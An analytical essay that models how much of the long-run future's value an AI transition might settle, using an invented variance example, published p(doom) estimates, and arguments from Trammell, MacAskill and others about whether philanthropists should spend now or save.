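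S should contain only what a well-informed observer could find out, such as who holds power, what goals the leading AI systems have and how easily each territory could defend itself. If S included the position of every particle, and physics were deterministic, S would fix V at any date, and the settled share would trivially be one.

### An example with invented numbers

In this example, V runs from 0 (a future with nothing of value) to 1 (the best feasible future). The spreads are standard deviations, so they have to be squared before they are added.

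| Outcome | Probability | Mean value | Spread the observer resolves by learning S | Spread that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lasting AI takeover | 15% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Human lock-in | 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Unsettled | 50% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |

In the lock-in row, for instance, an observer today doesn't know whose constitution will win. Finding out would typically move the expected value of the future up or down by 0.25, leaving a spread of only 0.05.

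The expected value of V is 0.365 and its variance is 0.0893. Differences between the four means contribute 0.0233 of that variance, the spreads that the observer resolves contribute 0.0203, and the remaining spreads contribute 0.0458. The settled share is therefore about 49%, and 51% of the variance would remain.

In this example, a settled share of 49% means roughly even odds of a world where nearly everything is settled and one where nothing is. In the unsettled branch, the remaining variance is 0.09, slightly more than today's. After a human lock-in it is 0.0025, less than 3% of today's. MacAskill's estimate of about a third can be read the same way, and the example gives that figure if the chance of lock-in falls to 14% and the chance of an unsettled world rises to 66%.

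Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each one matters.

| Change to the example | Settled share |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Lock-in gains 40 percentage points from the unsettled branch | 87% |
| Extinction has a 75% chance of leading to a replacement civilisation | 42% |
| The chance of extinction doubles, at the expense of the unsettled branch | 55% |
| The remaining spread after a takeover is 0.2 instead of 0.02 | 46% |
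| The spread resolved in a lock-in is 0.1 instead of 0.25 | 38% |
| The remaining spread in the unsettled branch is 0.2 instead of 0.3 | 68% |
| One percentage point moves from the unsettled branch to a permanent future worth −1 | 58% |

In the example, a replacement civilisation has a mean value of 0.4 and a spread of 0.3, like an unsettled human future. V after extinction then has a mean of 0.3 and a spread of about 0.31. The settled share falls by seven points even though extinction has only a 5% probability. This is partly because extinction is no longer clearly the worst outcome.

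The probability and spread of the unsettled branch matter most, since that branch supplies 98% of the remaining variance. The same proportional change in either has a similar effect. Moving a third of the branch's probability to lock-in gives a settled share of 64%, and reducing its spread by a third gives 68%. But people disagree far more about the probability than about the spread, which cannot go far above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who accepts Hanson's forecast of continued rivalry could put the probability at 90%, and someone who expects a decisive strategic advantage could put it at 5%.

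In the last row, a one-in-a-hundred chance of a permanent future as bad as the best future is good adds nine points, because variance gives great weight to extreme outcomes. Two people could therefore agree about every probability and still get different settled shares if they disagree about how bad the worst futures would be.

### What published estimates measure

No published estimate gives a probability for each of the four branches. "P(doom)" estimates usually cover only extinction and takeover. In a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, for example, just over half of the AI researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance that people will lose control of advanced AI in a way that causes extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The question did not cover dictatorships, bad treaties or any other way humans might ruin the future themselves.

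Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published estimates in 2023 that do count such outcomes. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with 15 points for takeovers by systems that humans build and 7 for cases where those systems stay under control but build smarter ones that take over. He gave a 20% chance that more than half of humanity dies within ten years of AI becoming able to make human labour obsolete. Takeovers account for 11 of those points, and war, terrorism and similar causes for the other 9.

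His broadest figure is a 46% chance that humanity will have irreversibly damaged its future within the same ten years. It consists of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without takeover, and 15% for everything else, such as people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. So about a third of the 46% involves neither takeover nor mass death.

Christiano treats these numbers as rough guesses with half a significant figure each, and says he might give 33% one day and 66% the next. He says only the 15% for takeover by human-built systems relates to his work. Among the researchers who commented on his post, one puts the broadest figure at 80% or 90%. Another is much more sceptical about permanent disasters without a takeover, because he thinks the world is robust and derailing it would take active effort.

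Two people with the same p(doom) could also have very different views about whether humans would still exist afterwards. One commenter on the post reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, gave a 12% chance of doom and at least a 9% chance of human extinction by 2050, which would make at least three-quarters of his doom early extinction. The commenter's own figures are 60% and 10%, which would make that share one-sixth.

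Christiano's 46% is a probability of irreversible harm, and the settled share also depends on what happens in the other 54% of cases. Suppose all of the 46% have the values the example gives to a lasting takeover. If the other 54% are unsettled, with the example's mean and spread, the settled share is about 36%. If those cases are all human lock-ins, the share is about 98%. His estimate is therefore compatible with nearly the whole range of views about permanence.

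Some futures also fit neither group. Another commenter contrasts a certain good future with a gamble that has a 10% chance of permanent utopia and a 90% chance of a thousand years under a sadistic dictator, followed by the same gamble again. The chance that utopia still hasn't arrived falls below 1% after about 45,000 years, so the far future is almost certainly good. But the gamble would be terrible for everyone alive in the meantime, and someone facing it would have good reason to slow down and try to improve the odds. The example shows that even a very long tyranny isn't necessarily irreversible.

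### Variance or influence

A high settled share is not enough to show that the present is the hinge of history. If a random event tomorrow fixed the value of the long-run future, the settled share would be one, but tomorrow would not be an influential time, because no amount of money or effort could change the result. People could also have great influence when the settled share is low, if they could greatly raise the expected value of every possible future while leaving each one uncertain.

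MacAskill's measure of influence depends on how far people can move the average of V with a given amount of resources, not on how much variance the transition removes. The share of variance removed matters indirectly, because it indicates how much will be left for later people to decide. But they can act on what is left only if they exist, hold some power and care about the same things as we do.

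Variance and influence differ most when humans lose control. After an extinction or a takeover, the future can still vary a great deal, but humans have no influence over it. Karnofsky gives two senses in which a century could be the most important for humanity, and one is that it could be humans' last chance to shape the world. That point therefore holds even if nothing can be locked in.

In the example, extinction and takeover together have a 20% probability, and human influence ends in both. After a human lock-in, whoever controls the arrangement holds that influence, and everyone else has little left. People in general have later chances to act only in the unsettled branch, so a person alive today should put the probability of those chances at about 50%, or only 10% in the version with more lock-in. Adding replacement civilisations lowers the settled share from 49% to 42%, but it leaves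 the 50% unchanged because it doesn't give later humans any more chances to act.

The hinge argument therefore depends on the claim that people now have more influence, in the sense that they can do more good with a unit of resources than anyone who might receive it later. In his 2020 chapter, MacAskill discusses a restricted version that compares the present only with times to which people could pass resources, perhaps the next thousand years. A donor has to make this restricted comparison, because a better opportunity in a million years matters to the donor only if a gift could reach the people who will have it.

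This version is still hard to defend if the unsettled branch is likely. If the future stays unsettled for several centuries, people in 2300 may understand AI and ethics much better and still have most of the future to decide. A defender could reply that people now can influence the probability of reaching such a world. In the example, moving one percentage point from extinction to the unsettled branch adds 0.004 to the expected value of the future. Raising the mean value of a human lock-in from 0.5 to 0.55 adds 0.015, nearly four times as much. Nobody can say which of the two would take fewer resources.

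### Spending now or saving

Donors can spend money on improving the long-run future now or invest it for people who will know more. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of MacAskill's chapter, the choice depends largely on whether the present is the hinge of history.

The case for saving comes largely from the economist Philip Trammell, whom Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) interviewed in *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...*. He points out that American shares have returned over 7% a year on average for a century. At that rate money doubles roughly every ten years and grows about a thousandfold in a hundred. A reason to spend now has to outweigh that growth. He also notes that a hundred-year lease on land costs about 90% of the price of owning it outright, so the right to the land from the hundredth year onwards costs only about 10%. Most people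 care so little about the distant future that anyone who does care can buy influence over it cheaply.

Later donors will also know more. MacAskill gives the example of a donor with a 60% chance of choosing the right project, who could pass the money to someone with an 80% chance. If the right project is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, the donor should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 to make the transfer.

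The transition changes this calculation because the later person may not be there to receive the money. If there is a 50% chance that they are there and still hold some power, their 80% becomes 40%, and the donor should spend now unless the money will grow by at least half. At a real return of 5% a year, that takes a little over eight years. If the chance is only 10%, the money has to grow to seven and a half times its original value, which takes about forty-one years.

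#### A rate of spending

Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, starts from a formula for a household that decides how fast to spend a fixed fund on itself:

α = (rγ − r + δ) / γ.

Here α is the fraction of the fund to spend each year, r is the interest rate, and δ is the rate at which the spender discounts the future. The number γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. When γ is 0.5, spending four times as much does twice as much good.

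A donor who is the only funder of a cause can use the same formula. If they are perfectly patient but expect a constant yearly chance that their money will become useless, that chance takes the place of δ. With γ at 1, the interest rate drops out, and a donor who expects a 2% yearly chance should spend 2% of the fund a year. With γ at 0.5 and interest at 5%, the donor should spend 3% a year if the chance is 4%, and 15% a year if it is 10%. If the chance is below 2.5%, there is no best schedule, because the donor always gains by waiting longer. A tiny difference in the expected risk can therefore determine whether a donor never spends or spends steadily.

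Michael Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, uses a simpler model for his own charitable fund. He assumes that money stops mattering after the singularity, the point at which AI transforms everything, and he wants to give an equal amount every year until then without knowing when it will come. His model gives no weight to the possibility that the transition leaves the future unsettled, so it is the limiting case in which the transition settles everything.

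A donor who thinks that some futures stay unsettled needs a different calculation, because the transition is a one-time risk rather than a constant one. Suppose there are only two times to spend, before and after the transition, with equally good opportunities at each. With γ at 0.5, the best share to spend before the transition depends on how much the savings grow and on the chance that they will still be useful afterward.

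| Growth of savings by the time after the transition | 100% chance that savings are useful | 50% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| Tenfold | 9% | 29% | 91% |
| A hundredfold | 1% | 4% | 50% |

With γ at 1, growth makes no difference, and the shares are 50%, 67% and 91%. The donor's view about the settled share affects the chance at the top of each column. That chance is at most the chance of an unsettled future, unless the donor expects to be on the winning side of a lock-in.

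Even the 50% column may be too generous, because old fortunes might not survive in an unsettled world. A war or revolution could destroy a foundation, or its trustees could drift from the founder's aims. However, a participant in the thread *Do short AI timelines demand short giving timelines* worries that if AI replaces nearly all human labour, wealth after the transition will depend mostly on wealth before it. People who had saved would then hold a growing share of the economy while billions of others needed help. This gives donors a reason to save only if they expect property rights to survive.

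#### Waiting for the intelligence explosion

MacAskill expects a decisive period soon, yet in 2026 he argued for holding on to most philanthropic money. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, an informal conversation about unfinished research, he and his colleague Tom Davidson say that investors who take transformative AI seriously could plausibly multiply their money ten to a hundred times. They would wait to spend most of it until the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. AI workers could then do research that organisations today cannot hire enough people for, and donors who adapted faster than large institutions could find extraordinary bargains.

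Unlike under Trammell's plan, the money only has to last until the explosion starts, when people presumably still have power, so the world doesn't have to stay unsettled afterwards. But donors would have to recognise the right moment and act very fast, in a period when centuries of development might fit into a decade. MacAskill himself worries that giving money away well may depend on learning from the real world one step at a time, which no amount of AI labour could speed up. He and Davidson also think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

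Carol N (2026) replies for the funding platform Manifund in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. MacAskill's draft suggests that a large donor might spend about 5% of their budget before the end of 2029, whereas Manifund recommends 30% to 50%. The main argument is that many future donors already hold shares in AI companies. A donor's billion dollars might be half of this year's funding. If it grows tenfold, so will everyone else's stake, and the ten billion could be about 1% of annual giving by then. Growth that others match doesn't increase the donor's share, so the donor moves towards the first row of the table, where spending before the transition is highest. Carol N also argues that new organisations need calendar time to learn and build trust, and that handing a fortune to AI systems to spend is a step towards the loss of control that donors want to prevent.

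The disagreement about crowding has a parallel in Trammell's model of two funders who care about the same cause but differ in patience. In the simplest equilibrium, the less patient funder pays for everything up to some date, and the more patient one pays for everything afterwards. The less patient funder also gains from moving first, because they can spend quickly and leave the later years to the other. Trammell has estimated elsewhere that a perfectly patient donor with as much money as one ordinary funder should start spending after about fifty years. People whose wealth is tied up in AI companies are in the position of the patient funder, however patient they are, so anyone with cash now is well placed to pay for the early years, even if they are just as patient.

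Both sides make assumptions about how much possible futures vary in value. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom a commenter on Carol N's post quotes, thinks money will matter far less after the explosion, because everyone will be dead, humanity will have lost, or things will be going well and money will be plentiful. Carol N answers that MacAskill expects the futures that humans survive to vary widely in value. In terms of the example, Mowshowitz treats the spread within human lock-in as small, while MacAskill treats it as the largest part of what is at stake. If the spread is large, and people decide during the explosion where in it the future falls, money available then could do an enormous amount of good.

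Nobody has estimated how much money could sway such decisions when governments and AI companies are making them. A donor who isn't sure can hedge by spending on things that also make later money more useful. MacAskill thinks the best gifts to make now may often be those that let donors give more effectively at the crucial time. Carol N agrees but thinks most ordinary grants do this, since they start organisations and show donors what works. Spending that makes a takeover or a seizure of power less likely similarly helps all savers, because it raises the chance that their savings will reach people who can use them. Trammell's own rule also supports some spending now. When COVID-19 struck, he advised patient donors not to spend on it, because most of its damage would be over within a few years. He told them to wait until they were richer or faced a crisis whose effects would last unusually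 long. The AI transition is such a crisis if it settles even a third of the long-run future.
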